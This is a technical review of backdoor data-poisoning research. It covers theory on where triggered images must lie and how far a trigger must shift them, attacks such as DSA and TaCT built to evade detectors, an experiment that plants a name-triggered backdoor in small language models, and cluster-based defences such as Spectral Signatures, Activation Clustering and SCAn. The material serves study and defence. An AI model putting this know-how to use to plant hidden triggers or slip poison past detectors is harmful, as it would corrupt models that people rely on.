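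One of their experiments shows that the clean model the attacker uses to design the triggers matters a great deal. When they replaced it with progressively smaller models, attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed above 99% before defence. After FST, it fell from 87% with the largest model to 44% with the smallest, and after FE-tuning it fell from 79% to 13%. They present the experiment as a check on the assumption of an ideal learner, but that assumption concerns the victim's model, and they weakened only the attacker's.

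A trigger's absence from clean data might protect a backdoor from fine-tuning, but it can also help the defender. In distillation, a new network is trained to imitate the outputs of an existing one. If the defender uses only clean images for this, the new network isn't trained on the old one's response to the trigger, so it usually doesn't acquire the backdoor. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead used patterns that are common in clean images as triggers, and more than 96% of their attacks still succeeded after distillation on clean data.

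### What the detectors found

If nearly all triggered images have a density ratio below 0.01, a defender who could calculate the ratio would find them while flagging at most 1% of clean images. But defenders don't know the poisoned distribution, so they can't calculate the ratio and have to rely on other signs.

Wang, Li and Wong tried several methods that look for such signs. Neural Cleanse searches for one small pattern that would send images of any class to the same label. It did not flag the DSA models, and they point out that DSA's triggers differ from image to image, leaving no common pattern to find. STRIP overlays an input with other images and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable, but DSA's images behaved like clean ones. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced predictions also looked normal. Two other methods tried to remove the neurons responsible for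 the backdoor. One found almost none to remove, and the other stopped the attack only after removing so many that accuracy on clean images also collapsed.

SampDetox, which perturbs images to find and remove poison before training, was far more effective. On CIFAR-10, it reduced DSA's success to 17.0% with a clean accuracy of 90.3%, though DSA still succeeded more than twice as often as the next-best attack (7.6%). Wang, Li and Wong's conclusion that all the defences failed to neutralise DSA is hard to reconcile with this result.

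They did not test any detector that looks for a separate cluster of latent representations, although their criterion places the poison away from the clean data. The experiments therefore don't show whether the distinctness that helps a model learn the backdoor would also let such a detector find it.

### Poison in the gaps between classes

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, also recommend placing triggered images where there is little clean data. In a network's latent representations, images of each class tend to gather around a centre. Feng and colleagues choose the sparse band about halfway between the centres, where the network is least sure which class to predict. They argue that a few images with the target label can move the decision boundary across the whole band, and that clean accuracy will hardly change because so few clean images lie there.

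On CIFAR-10, their attack needed only five poisoned images, or 0.01% of the training set. Across three datasets and six kinds of network, with both dirty and clean labels, the attack's success rate was above 90% in nearly all cases and never below 87%. The strongest earlier attack in their comparison reached 39% on CIFAR-10.

The formula for the ideal learner helps to explain why a place between classes might be useful. The target class does not need a probability of 50% to win, only more than any other class. Let ℓ(x) be the lead that the most likely other class has over the target class in a clean model. The ideal learner then chooses the target class when

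$$r(x)<\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1}{\ell(x)}$$

At ρ = 0.01%, an image that a clean model is certain about needs a density ratio below 0.0001. If the other class leads by only 1 percentage point, the ratio only has to be below 0.01. The study therefore supports the density argument that poisoned images lie where clean images are scarce, but it also shows that an image can be less rare if a clean model is less certain about it.

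Feng and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of poisoned images, while the damage to clean accuracy grows only in proportion to that number. The proof assumes that few clean images lie near the boundary, which is part of what needs to be shown. It also assumes that each poisoned image acts independently and that the loss has a simple bowl shape, which the loss of a deep network generally lacks. The combined push from the poisoned images must also exceed the width of the band. In the proof this push is at most proportional to the share of poisoned images, so five among 50,000 can move the boundary across only a very thin band. Feng and colleagues don't estimate density ratios, and their experiments don't separate the effect of scarcity from that of ambiguity.

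Feng and colleagues also understate the loss in clean accuracy. They put it below 0.5%, but it reached 7.6 percentage points in their own results on TinyImageNet. An ideal learner with 0.01% poison could lose at most about 0.01 points, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how these networks behaved.

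## How far a trigger must move an image when data are limited

Even without an attack, a learner with only n training images makes errors that an ideal learner with unlimited data would avoid. Wang, Kundu and colleagues derived bounds on the real learner's errors when an attacker moves every poisoned image by the same amount. An October 2023 preprint by Wang and colleagues had concluded that the key to a successful attack is to separate poisoned from clean data "in a probabilistic sense". Their theorems turn this requirement into a minimum trigger length.

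### A constant shift

An image is a list of p numbers, or a point in p-dimensional space. The numbers can be pixel values or a latent representation. The model of Wang and colleagues has two classes, 0 and 1, and class 0 is the target. With probability ρ, the attacker adds a fixed list of numbers η to a training image and labels it 0. The poisoned distribution is therefore the clean distribution moved by η, and the length ‖η‖ is the distance it moves.

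Wang and colleagues measure a model's error by its risk, the average loss between the probability the model outputs and the correct one. On triggered images the correct probability of class 1 is 0, because the attacker wants the label 0. The attack succeeds if both of the poisoned model's risks stay within a constant multiple of a clean model's risk as n grows:

$$\max\{r_{\text{clean}}(\hat f_{\text{poisoned}}),\; r_{\text{trig}}(\hat f_{\text{poisoned}})\}\;\lesssim\; r_{\text{clean}}(\hat f_{\text{clean}})$$

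Under this definition, an attack can count as successful even if the poisoned model has ten times the risk of a clean one. But if the clean model's risk shrinks to zero, an attack that always fails on 0.1% of triggered images does not count, because 0.1% eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the clean risk.

### The bounds

Let $h(t)$ be the probability that a clean image lies more than $t$ from the mean of its class, measured along the direction of η. (If the two classes differ, take the larger probability.) Let $r_{\text{mix}}$ be the poisoned model's risk on new examples from the distribution it was trained on. With absolute error as the loss, the upper bounds are

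$$r_{\text{clean}}\le\frac{r_{\text{mix}}+h(\|\eta\|/4)}{1-\rho},\qquad r_{\text{trig}}\le\frac{r_{\text{mix}}+h(\|\eta\|/4)}{\rho}$$

The term $r_{\text{mix}}$ is ordinary learning error, which more data reduces. The term $h$ comes from the overlap between clean and poisoned images. It shrinks when the trigger moves images farther, but not when more data are added.

The lower bounds show that some harm from overlap is unavoidable. Let $g$ be the lowest density of clean class-1 images within a fixed small distance of the point $m_1-\eta$, where $m_1$ is the mean of class 1. Then, for constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ that do not depend on n,

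$$r_{\text{clean}}\ge C_1\rho\, g-C_2\, r_{\text{mix}},\qquad r_{\text{trig}}\ge C_1(1-\rho)\,g-C_2\, r_{\text{mix}}$$

The upper bounds require that if η points from class 0 towards class 1, at an angle θ to the line between the class means, its length is at least 4 cos θ times the distance between those means. A shorter shift in that direction could put images labelled 0 in the middle of class 1.

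### Why the direction of least variance is best

Wang and colleagues then assume that each class is Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud that may be wide in some directions and narrow in others. They prove that, for a given length, the shift that minimizes the bounds points along the direction of least variance. A minimized bound does not always mean a minimized risk, but the result is easy to confirm for a single class. If the cloud has standard deviation s along one of its axes, a shift along that axis gives a total variation distance of

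$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\eta\|}{2s}\right)-1$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. The distance depends on the length of the shift in standard deviations, so the narrowest direction separates the images most.

For the required length, suppose a clean model's risk falls like $n^{-\gamma}$, and let v be the least variance. The tail term $h(\|\eta\|/4)$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-\|\eta\|^2/(32v)}$. The attack succeeds if this falls at least as fast as $n^{-\gamma}$, and taking logarithms gives

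$$\|\eta\|^2\ge 32\,v\,\gamma\,\ln n$$

Conversely, they show that the attack fails if the squared length is at most c ln n, where c is a constant below 2vγ. Their proof is meant for squared error, but this step leaves out the exponents that squared error requires. Including them changes the 2 to 1/2 but keeps the ln n, so the theorem still holds.

The required trigger length grows very slowly with the number of training images, n. If the squared length is exactly proportional to ln n, going from 5,000 to 50,000 images increases the length by about 13%. The length grows only because success is defined as matching a clean model whose error approaches zero. An attacker satisfied with a 99% success rate needs a fixed number of standard deviations, however large the training set is.

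### A worked simulation

Wang and colleagues tested the theorem on points in a plane. Class 1 has its mean at (−3, 0) and class 0 at (3, 0), and both have variance 3 horizontally and 1/2 vertically. Each training set has 100 points and ρ is 0.2. The shifts have length 1, 3 or 5 and make an angle of 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° or 180° with the direction from class 0 to class 1.

The table gives the attack success rate on class-1 points for an ideal learner in this setting, calculated directly from the densities. The horizontal shifts are at 0°, so they move class-1 points away from class 0.

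| Length | Vertical shift, in standard deviations | Attack success | Horizontal shift, in standard deviations | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 44% | 0.6 | 3% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 97% | 1.7 | 53% |
| 5 | 7.1 | over 99.9% | 2.9 | 84% |

The experiment used a kernel smoother, which predicts a weighted average of the training labels, giving nearby points more weight. Over 20 repetitions with 1,000 test points each, the error on triggered points fell as the shift got longer and was lowest at 90°, as the theorem predicts. The error on clean points changed less, but was higher at small angles. At 0° and length 5, for example, the poisoned class-0 points are labelled 0 but centred at −2, close to the centre of class 1 at −3.

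At 180° the shift moves class-1 points towards class 0. When the shift has length 5, a clean ideal learner would already label 88% of the shifted class-1 points as 0, so a low error in this case is little evidence of a backdoor.

The simulation also shows how loose the upper bounds are. For a vertical shift of length 3, the bound on the triggered risk is above 1, so any model satisfies it. For length 5, the bound is still at least 0.39, although an ideal learner almost never fails. For horizontal shifts (0°), the condition on the angle requires a length of 24, so the bounds cover none of those in the table.

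### How an invisible trigger can be distinct

The overlap between the distributions of clean and poisoned images depends on how much clean images vary in the direction the trigger moves them, but a person judges a trigger by how much it changes the picture. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so photographs vary little along fine patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel.

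A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255. A trigger that changes each number by 1 is invisible, but it moves the image a distance of √3,072, or about 55. Suppose clean images vary in that direction with a standard deviation of 5. The trigger then moves them by 11 standard deviations, and the total variation distance between clean and triggered images is almost exactly 1.

In the extreme case, clean images don't vary at all in some direction, and Wang and colleagues prove that any shift in that direction then succeeds, however small. For example, if all the clean points lie on a horizontal line, raising some of them slightly gives a poisoned distribution that doesn't overlap the clean one. Wang and colleagues argue that image data often has such directions, and that this explains why imperceptible triggers succeed.

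Manoj and Blum use the same geometry to calculate memorization capacity, the number of extra groups of inputs that a model can label arbitrarily. If a linear classifier works in d dimensions but clean images occupy only s of them, its capacity is at least d − s, and an attacker could plant that many backdoors at once. The attacker may not need to know which directions are unused, because a random direction works with high probability if d is large enough compared with s and the classes are well enough separated.

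An attack can succeed exactly when the capacity for the triggers available to the attacker is at least 1. Unlike the Gaussian theorem, this result requires a model that fits the training set perfectly.

Capacity doesn't strictly require an unused direction. In one of Manoj and Blum's examples, clean data fills the whole interval from 0 to 1, and the learner can switch labels more often than the true rule does. With two extra switches, it can give a false label to a single point, which has probability zero in the clean data. Poison concentrated at that point is completely distinct from the clean distribution, even though clean data surrounds it.

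### Why "any length" requires enough data

The claim that any shift in an unused direction succeeds holds for a fixed shift as n grows, so it does not guarantee that an arbitrarily faint trigger will work with 50,000 images. The poisoned model has to switch from one label to the other within the distance ‖η‖, so a smaller shift requires it to learn a more abrupt function.

Wang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the poisoned distribution is as easy to learn as the clean one, up to a constant factor. That factor can grow as the shift gets shorter. Their example of a typical learning rate, $n^{-2/(p+2)}$, is also very slow for images. With p = 3,072, going from 1 to 50,000 training images would reduce the risk by only 0.7%. The theorem is more plausible for latent representations with few dimensions, or for networks that exploit image structure this rate does not reflect.

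Another theorem by Manoj and Blum gives an example of a trigger that is too short. Suppose a linear classifier must keep every training image at least a certain distance, its margin, from the boundary between the classes. If the trigger is no longer than the largest margin possible on clean data, the classifier can't fit a training set with enough poison while keeping that margin, because an image and its triggered copy are too close together to be on opposite sides of the boundary. This holds even if the trigger lies in an unused direction.

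### Trigger strength on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of length with a small patch in the lower-right corner, at a poisoning rate of 5%. They set all the pixels in the patch to the same value, which they varied from 1 (almost black) to 30 (still very dark). These are their results for a ResNet, a common type of image network.

| Pixel value | MNIST clean accuracy | MNIST attack success | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success |
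|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 72% | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% | 81% | 62% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| 15 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

Attack success and clean accuracy rose with the pixel value on both datasets, apart from one small dip in clean accuracy, but the two datasets test different things.

MNIST digits are surrounded by black, so the corner pixels are 0 in clean images, and the patch shifts them by a constant amount. Even a patch value of 1 makes the poisoned images completely distinct, so an ideal learner would be right every time. With this value, the network's attack success was only 72%, and its clean accuracy was 17 percentage points lower than with the strongest patch. An ideal learner can lose at most 5.3 points at this poisoning rate. This network therefore needed the poisoned images to differ enough for it to learn the difference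 easily, as well as being distinct.

On CIFAR-10 the corner contains part of a photograph, so replacing it changes each image by a different amount. The average pixel value in CIFAR-10 is roughly 120, so a patch of value 30 is usually closer to the original pixels than a patch of value 1. Raising the value therefore tends to shorten the shift, so the effect of length that the theorem describes can't explain the improvement in the table. The improvement may occur because photographs with nearly black corners are fairly common, while a uniform patch of value 30 is rarer.

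### The directions of four known attacks

Wang and colleagues also examined four attacks on CIFAR-10: the ordinary patch, the warping attack WaNet, and two adaptive attacks designed to avoid separate latent representations. For each dimension of the data, they divided the difference between clean and poisoned images by the standard deviation and plotted the result against the variance. WaNet and the adaptive attacks produced larger relative changes in dimensions with low variance. Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that these attacks are more effective than the patch.

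The plots are weak evidence for this. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a change look larger where the variance is low, so even an attack that changed every dimension equally would show the same pattern. The least-variance direction is also usually a combination of many pixels, so a plot of separate dimensions can miss it. The plots also don't show success rates for the four attacks being compared, and the ordinary patch already succeeds almost every time in many other experiments.

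### Distance and the adaptability hypothesis

The kernel smoother in the simulation also helps to explain the adaptability hypothesis of Xian and colleagues, that adding distant data has little effect on predictions for the original data. Suppose a clean image has 10 clean training images one unit away and 20 poisoned ones five units away, and the smoother weights them by a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The poisoned images then get about 0.001% of the total weight. If they were also one unit away, they would get two thirds of it.

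For deep networks it remains a hypothesis, which Xian and colleagues supported with experiments on standard image datasets. The hypothesis concerns clean accuracy, but the backdoor itself works for a similar reason in a kernel smoother, where a triggered image is close to the poisoned images and far from clean ones.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses how well the backdoor works in kernel ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of similarities to the training images and penalizes large weights. If the attacker adds m nearly identical poisoned images, the change in the prediction for a triggered image is proportional to

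$$\frac{m}{n\lambda+m}$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With n = 50,000 and λ = 0.001, for example, 50 poisoned images produce half of the maximum effect.

Granziol identifies a "near-clone" regime in which the poison is effective but leaves almost no trace in one statistic, the curvature of the loss as the input changes. In the theory, "near-clone" means that the triggered test image nearly matches the poison, not that poisoned images nearly match clean ones. Granziol assumes that clean images have negligible influence in this regime. The poison is still distinct from clean data, although this statistic does not reveal the difference.

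Granziol also plots CIFAR-10 images along the two directions in which their pixels vary most, where poisoned images are indistinguishable from clean images of their original class. The least-variance theorem gives a reason to expect this even when the poison is distinct, because a small shift is hardest to see along the directions of greatest variance.

### A fixed poisoning rate and a single peak

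Wang and colleagues' bounds hold the poisoning rate ρ fixed as n grows. The bound on triggered images divides by ρ, so it is useless when ρ is small. At ρ = 0.04%, dividing by ρ multiplies both error terms by 2,500.

They leave open what happens when ρ shrinks towards zero, and conjecture that the answer depends on the learning algorithm as well as the clean distribution. A nearest-neighbour classifier shows why the algorithm matters. If it takes a majority vote among the 51 closest training images, 20 poisoned images can never form a majority, however distinct they are. In Manoj and Blum's results, by contrast, the attack needs enough poisoned images, but they can be a tiny share of the training set.

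An MNIST experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with the idea that a model needs enough poisoned examples to learn a trigger. With a corner patch of value 5, attack success was 41% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 92% at 1% and 98% at 5%. Clean accuracy was still 98% when half the training set was poisoned, and fell to 42% only when 99% of it was. Poisoned images this distinct do little harm to clean accuracy until few clean images are left.

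The theory also assumes that the density of each class falls steadily with distance from its mean, at least far from the mean, which is why a longer shift is always better in the analysis. But suppose a class consists of two narrow clusters at −5 and 5. A shift of 5 moves the images to 0 and 10, where there are no clean images. A shift of 10 moves them to 5 and 15, so half of the poisoned images land among clean ones. If real classes have several clusters, as birds in the sky and birds on the ground might, a longer shift can make poisoned images less distinct from clean ones.

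The theorems cover only dirty-label attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest in an appendix that the same method extends to clean-label attacks, but they don't prove a bound.

### Which images carry the trigger

In the constant-shift model, the attacker picks images at random, so η and ρ fully specify the attack. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, kept the trigger and the number of poisoned images fixed and varied only which images received the trigger. They used a pretrained network to group the candidates by similarity, then poisoned one typical image from each group.

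With 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a patch attack succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 81.2% when the images were picked at random. On Imagenette, with 23 images, the rates were 96.1% and 68.3%. These rates are averages over five runs. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

The mix of classes does not explain the improvement. When Yang and colleagues picked images at random but kept the same number from each class, attack success on CIFAR-10 was 11 percentage points lower than with their method. When they kept the groups but took a random image from each, it was 7 points lower.

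They explain the result with a bound on how well poisoning a few images approximates poisoning the whole pool of candidates. Poisoning an image changes the direction in which training adjusts the network. Ideally, poisoning the few selected images would produce the same average change as poisoning every candidate. The bound on the difference is smaller when each candidate is close to some selected image and when the selected images represent equal shares of the pool. It holds only for small changes around a given network, so it motivates the method but does not predict attack success.

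All of these selections used the same patch, so the poison was almost completely distinct from clean images every time, and the differences in attack success must come from something else. One selection rule, which minimizes the distance to the most poorly covered candidate, tends to include outliers among the 20 images. Its success rate averaged only about 51% and varied widely between runs. Unusual content makes the poison even less like ordinary clean images, and here it seems to have made the trigger harder to learn. The most effective poisoned images had a rare trigger on otherwise typical pictures.

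### Clean images that strengthen the poison

The clean images in the training set can also affect whether a network learns a trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can create a backdoor that the poison alone does not create. The experiments used two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, and a small fully connected network for MNIST.

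They first trained the MNIST network on correctly labelled digits of all ten classes. They then trained it on 500 digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7, and on 2,000 correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. Afterwards the network classified patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time, but did so for only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s.

Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised the share of patched test digits classified as 7 to 60.5%, even though the poisoning rate fell from 20% to about 4%. Without the patch, at most 0.3% of these test digits were classified as 7. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead of 0s to 4s lowered the share to 6.2%, so the amount of clean data did not cause the increase.

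In the original set, every digit from 0 to 4 had both the patch and the label 7, so the network could use either the shape or the patch to predict the label. The added digits had the same shapes but different labels, which made the patch the better predictor. The patched images already differed from the clean ones, but the network could not learn which difference mattered until it was trained on this contrast. The training set in an ordinary attack on CIFAR-10 already provides the contrast, because it contains thousands of correctly labelled ships and frogs without the patch.

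Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a ridge regression that has one feature for the task and one for the trigger. The fraction of the unwanted behaviour that the trigger brings out is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

$n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how strongly the penalty discourages using the task and the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%.

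In the corresponding experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt used to produce them included the name "Michael". The trained model never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for prompts with other names or no name, the trained model answered 72% of prompts containing "Michael" in German and none of the others. For Gemma-3-4b-it, the same addition raised the rate of German answers to prompts containing "Michael" from 0% to 98.7%.

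The trigger still had to distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. When they removed the names from all the examples, the rate was 0% in all nine settings they tried. With 50,000 or more poisoned examples, Gemma-3-4b-it learned the backdoor even without clean data, which the regression does not explain. Too much clean data can weaken the effect, once training batches contain fewer than one poisoned example on average.

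## Detectors that look for a separate cluster

A defender doesn't know in advance the direction in which poisoned images differ from clean ones. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers published four defences that rely on latent separability to find this direction. Each trains a network on the suspect data, computes the representations of the training images, and checks whether the images in a class form one group or two.

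### The direction of greatest variance

Tran and colleagues published the first of the four, Spectral Signatures, in 2018. It has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For all images with a given label, take the representations from a layer near the end of the network and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction v in which these representations vary most, called the top singular vector.
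4. Give each image an outlier score, its squared distance from the average along v.
5. Discard the images with the highest scores. The defender guesses an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and discards 1.5 times that many from every class.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

If $R(x_i)$ is the representation of image $x_i$ and $\bar R$ is the class average, the score is

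$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The method relies on the effect that a second group has on the variance of a class. Let ε be the share of poison in the class and Δ the difference between the average clean and average poisoned representation. The covariance matrix, which records the variance in every direction, is then

$$\Sigma_{\text{class}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}}+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

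The last term adds variance ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between the two averages and none at right angles to it. If the added variance is large enough, v points roughly along that line, and the poisoned images get the highest scores.

Tran and colleagues call the two groups ε-spectrally separable if some threshold t satisfies both of these conditions, where μ is the average of the whole class:

$$\Pr_{\text{clean}}\big[\,|(X-\mu)\cdot v|>t\,\big]<\varepsilon,\qquad \Pr_{\text{poison}}\big[\,|(X-\mu)\cdot v|<t\,\big]<\varepsilon$$

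They prove that this holds whenever

$$\|\Delta\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where σ² is at least as large as the variance of either group in any direction.

For a 5% share of poison, the squared distance must be at least 120σ², so the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart. At that distance the poison adds 0.0475 × 120σ² = 5.7σ² to the variance along the line between the averages. The variance within each group is at most σ² in any direction, so v has to lie close to that line. The required distance grows as the share of poison shrinks, from about 8 standard deviations at 10% to 24 at 1%.

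Even when the condition holds, clean images could outrank poisoned ones. If 5% of the class is poisoned, almost 5% of the clean images may also score above the threshold, so discarding the top 7.5% of the class is guaranteed to catch only about 55% of the poisoned images.

In practice the method did better than its guarantee, even with the poisoned and clean images closer together than the guarantee requires. Tran and colleagues report how far 500 poisoned airplanes moved the average representation of the "bird" class. Their figures imply that the poisoned and clean averages were about 4 standard deviations apart, roughly half the distance the condition requires for that share of poison. The proof has to cover very irregular distributions, which real representations apparently don't resemble.

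For their main experiment, they trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 poisoned images taken from one class and labelled as another. The trigger was a single pixel, an X or an L, with varying colours and positions. With 500 poisoned images, the defence left at most 7 in the training set in the main results. With 250, it left at most 57, and in most cases 10 or fewer. After retraining, the share of triggered images assigned to the target class was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained only on clean data. Clean accuracy stayed at about 92 to 93%, even though a limit of 500 means discarding 750 images from each of the ten classes.

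Tran and colleagues tested the defence on a class whose clean images vary widely, which should make it harder to check. They merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and added poisoned automobiles. The defence removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. Simpler statistics worked less well. The lengths of the representations, for example, overlapped substantially between clean and poisoned images.

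### Splitting every class in two

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), published in the same month, describes a defence called Activation Clustering. It takes the activations of the last hidden layer, groups them by label and reduces each one to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which separates data into statistically independent signals. It then splits each class into two clusters with k-means. K-means starts with two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

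Because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, the defender needs a rule to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three rules on clean and poisoned versions of ten classes.

One rule uses cluster sizes, since clean classes often split fairly evenly, while poison usually formed a small cluster of its own. But two clean classes split 30 to 70, and a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29 to 71, so a detector could not tell these classes apart by size alone.

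Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer images are to their own cluster than to the other one. It is near 1 when the two clusters are tight and distant, and near 0 when the split is arbitrary. The clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11, and the poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, which misses some poisoned classes. The warning signs, for example, scored 0.09 with and without poison.

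Exclusionary reclassification was the rule that worked best. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and then uses it to classify the images in that cluster. The new network gives most clean images their original label, but it classifies a patched stop sign labelled "speed limit" as a stop sign. The score is the number of images that keep their label divided by the number assigned to the most common other class, and a score below 1 indicates poison. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5. However, the rule relies on poisoned images having false labels. In a clean-label attack the removed images belong to the target class, so the new network may give them their old label and the cluster may pass as clean.

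The clustering itself was almost perfect in these experiments. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class with digits from the class before it, and the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when the same procedure was applied to the raw pixels. The clustering made no mistakes on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison, or on film reviews with 10%. It was at least 99.9% accurate on classes with several natural subgroups, such as a class of 7s, 8s and 9s that contained poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s.

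These are large shares of poison. On the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues couldn't plant a backdoor at all with 10% or less.

### Why the poison forms a cluster

Chen and colleagues explain the separation by noting that a patched stop sign still looks like a stop sign, and that a network with a successful backdoor can still tell stop signs from speed limit signs. Training doesn't require the network to separate images within a class, so the clean ones stay together. In a plot of the mixed class of digits, the poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s lay close to clean 4s, 5s and 6s.

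Qi and colleagues describe two other possible causes, both involving the trigger. The first is that the network has to give the trigger enough weight to outweigh the image's real content, such as all the evidence for "ship" in a patched picture of a ship. The trigger then produces a strong signal that only poisoned images carry, which separates them from clean ones.

The second is that the network learns a shortcut. The rule that a patch means "bird" doesn't depend on wings or beaks, so the network in effect learns two unrelated tasks that share an output. It therefore need not represent patched ships and real birds in the same way.

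In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested how much the trigger alone determines the network's classification. They put a small box on 200 GTSRB traffic signs from one class, 0.5% of the training set. The network assigned 99.6% of triggered images from that class to the target, but also 54.6% of triggered images across all classes. The latter figure rose to 95.8% with 2,000 poisoned images spread over ten classes, but only to 67.1% with 2,000 from one class, so the variety of the poisoned images mattered more than their number.

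They also put the trigger on random images that belonged to none of the 43 classes. The network assigned at least 98.7% of these to the target class, even when all the poison had come from one class. This supports the idea of a shortcut, because the trigger was enough without any of the source class's content. It is weaker evidence that the trigger overrides content, since these images contained no traffic sign that could have led the network to another class. With 200 poisoned images from one class, the network still classified almost half of the triggered signs by their content.

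The explanations can all be partly true, and their importance may vary between attacks. Poisoned images from different source classes should form separate groups if the content of the source class dominates, and a single group if the trigger does. Tang and colleagues plotted poisoned images from two source classes and found that the two groups largely overlapped but stayed apart from the clean images of the target class.

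None of these causes makes separation necessary. The last layer of a network computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. With ten classes, at most nine directions affect which score is highest. If the representation has 64 numbers, two groups of images can differ in at least 55 directions without any effect on the prediction. The network can also give both groups the same representation. For the attack to work, a patched ship's representation only has to give "bird" the highest score, so it can lie among the representations of real birds.

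### One bell curve or two

If the trigger's dominance causes the separation, an attacker could reduce it by making the trigger less dominant. Tang and colleagues did this with an attack called TaCT, in which the trigger works only on images from one source class. Besides the usual poisoned images, the training set contains "cover" images from other classes, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network therefore has to use the image's content as well as the trigger.

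TaCT's poisoned images overlapped with the clean images along the two directions in which the target class varied most. Activation Clustering had to flag 77.5% of the clean GTSRB classes to detect 95% of the poisoned ones. Against an ordinary attack, it detected 95% without flagging any clean classes.

Their own defence, SCAn, uses information from the other classes. It assumes that a representation is the sum of two parts:

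$$r=\mu_t+e$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the identity of class t and $e$ is variation such as pose or lighting, which has the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, for example, a smile should change the representation in much the same way for every person. The defender can therefore estimate the covariance matrix S of $e$ from a small set of trusted images and use it for all classes.

SCAn then fits two models to each class, a single Gaussian with covariance S and a mixture of two Gaussians with different averages but the same covariance S. To fit the mixture, SCAn divides the images into two groups at random, estimates the averages, reassigns each image to the closer group, and repeats. This resembles k-means, except that S determines the distances, so differences count more in directions where clean images vary little.

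A likelihood-ratio test compares the two models. If $\mu_j$ is the average of the group to which an image belongs, the statistic is

$$J_t=\sum_{r}\Big[(r-\mu_t)^{\top}S^{-1}(r-\mu_t)-(r-\mu_j)^{\top}S^{-1}(r-\mu_j)\Big]$$

It measures how much closer the images are to their group's average than to the average of the whole class. When all the averages are ordinary means, this simplifies to

$$J_t=n\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,D^2$$

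where n is the number of images in the class, ε is the share in the smaller group, and D is the distance between the groups in standard deviations of the normal variation. The factor ε(1−ε) is the same one that appears in the covariance formula for Spectral Signatures.

Two groups always fit the data better than one, so a large J alone doesn't show that a class is poisoned. Splitting a single bell curve down the middle gives a J of about 0.64n, or 3,200 for a clean class of 5,000 images. A group of 500 poisoned images exceeds this if D is at least 2.7, but a group of 50 does so only if D is at least 8. SCAn therefore compares the classes with one another. It measures how far each class's J lies from the median J, divides that distance by about 1.5 times the median distance across classes, and flags the class if the result exceeds 7.4.

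Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 networks with TaCT backdoors on GTSRB and 320 on CIFAR-10, and gave SCAn 1,000 clean images. When set to detect 95% of the poisoned classes, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of the clean classes on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10, while Activation Clustering wrongly flagged 21.1% on CIFAR-10. SCAn also worked in tests where the trusted images made up only 0.3% of the dataset, and in others where up to 17% of the trusted images were poisoned.

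The assumption that variation is the same in every class is more plausible for faces and traffic signs than for birds and trucks, though it did no visible harm on CIFAR-10. Natural subgroups can also raise the statistic. In a face dataset, classes for people with both baby and adult photographs scored higher than other clean classes, but well below the poisoned ones.

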